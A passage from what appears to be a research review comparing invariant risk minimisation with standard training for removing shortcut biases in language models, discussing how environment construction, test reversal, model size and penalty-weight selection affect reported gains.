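The same task can give different results depending on how researchers define the environments. In their review, Grunenwald and colleagues note that Dranker and colleagues found limited benefits when they treated the genres of a language-inference dataset as environments, and better results when they built environments in which a known bias varied. The review describes a similar pattern in a 2022 study of language modelling by Peyrard and colleagues, with clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than across broad collections of text. Yoshida and Slavakis's results fit this pattern too, since IRMv1 clearly beat ERM only on their two coloured datasets.

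Constructed tests, however, vary the shortcut between training environments, which gives the penalty something to detect, and usually reverse it at test, which maximises the accuracy lost by relying on it. A natural grouping may do neither. The BERT experiment shows how much the reversal matters. IRM trailed ERM by 1.2 points when the marker was as reliable as in training, led by 2.1 when the marker was right a third of the time, and led by 4.3 when it was always wrong. On a natural benchmark where shortcuts only weaken, a penalty could therefore work as designed and still produce no visible gain.

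The large gains in text also come from using a linear layer with 768 inputs, which cannot memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels. A large network can fit every example, and the penalty then vanishes. Grunenwald and colleagues name full fine-tuning and naturally occurring environments as the next steps, and did not compare IRM with other ways of reducing bias, such as Group DRO. Dranker and colleagues trained BERT itself and found much smaller gains, but their shortcut was also weaker relative to the text, so the difference cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

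Finally, researchers who build a shortcut into a test can also build a sample in which the shortcut is reversed, and choose the penalty weight that does best on it. Users of natural groupings lack such a sample and would have to choose the weight using held-out training data. In DomainBed's version of the original Colored MNIST test, that method led to a model that was right 10% of the time.
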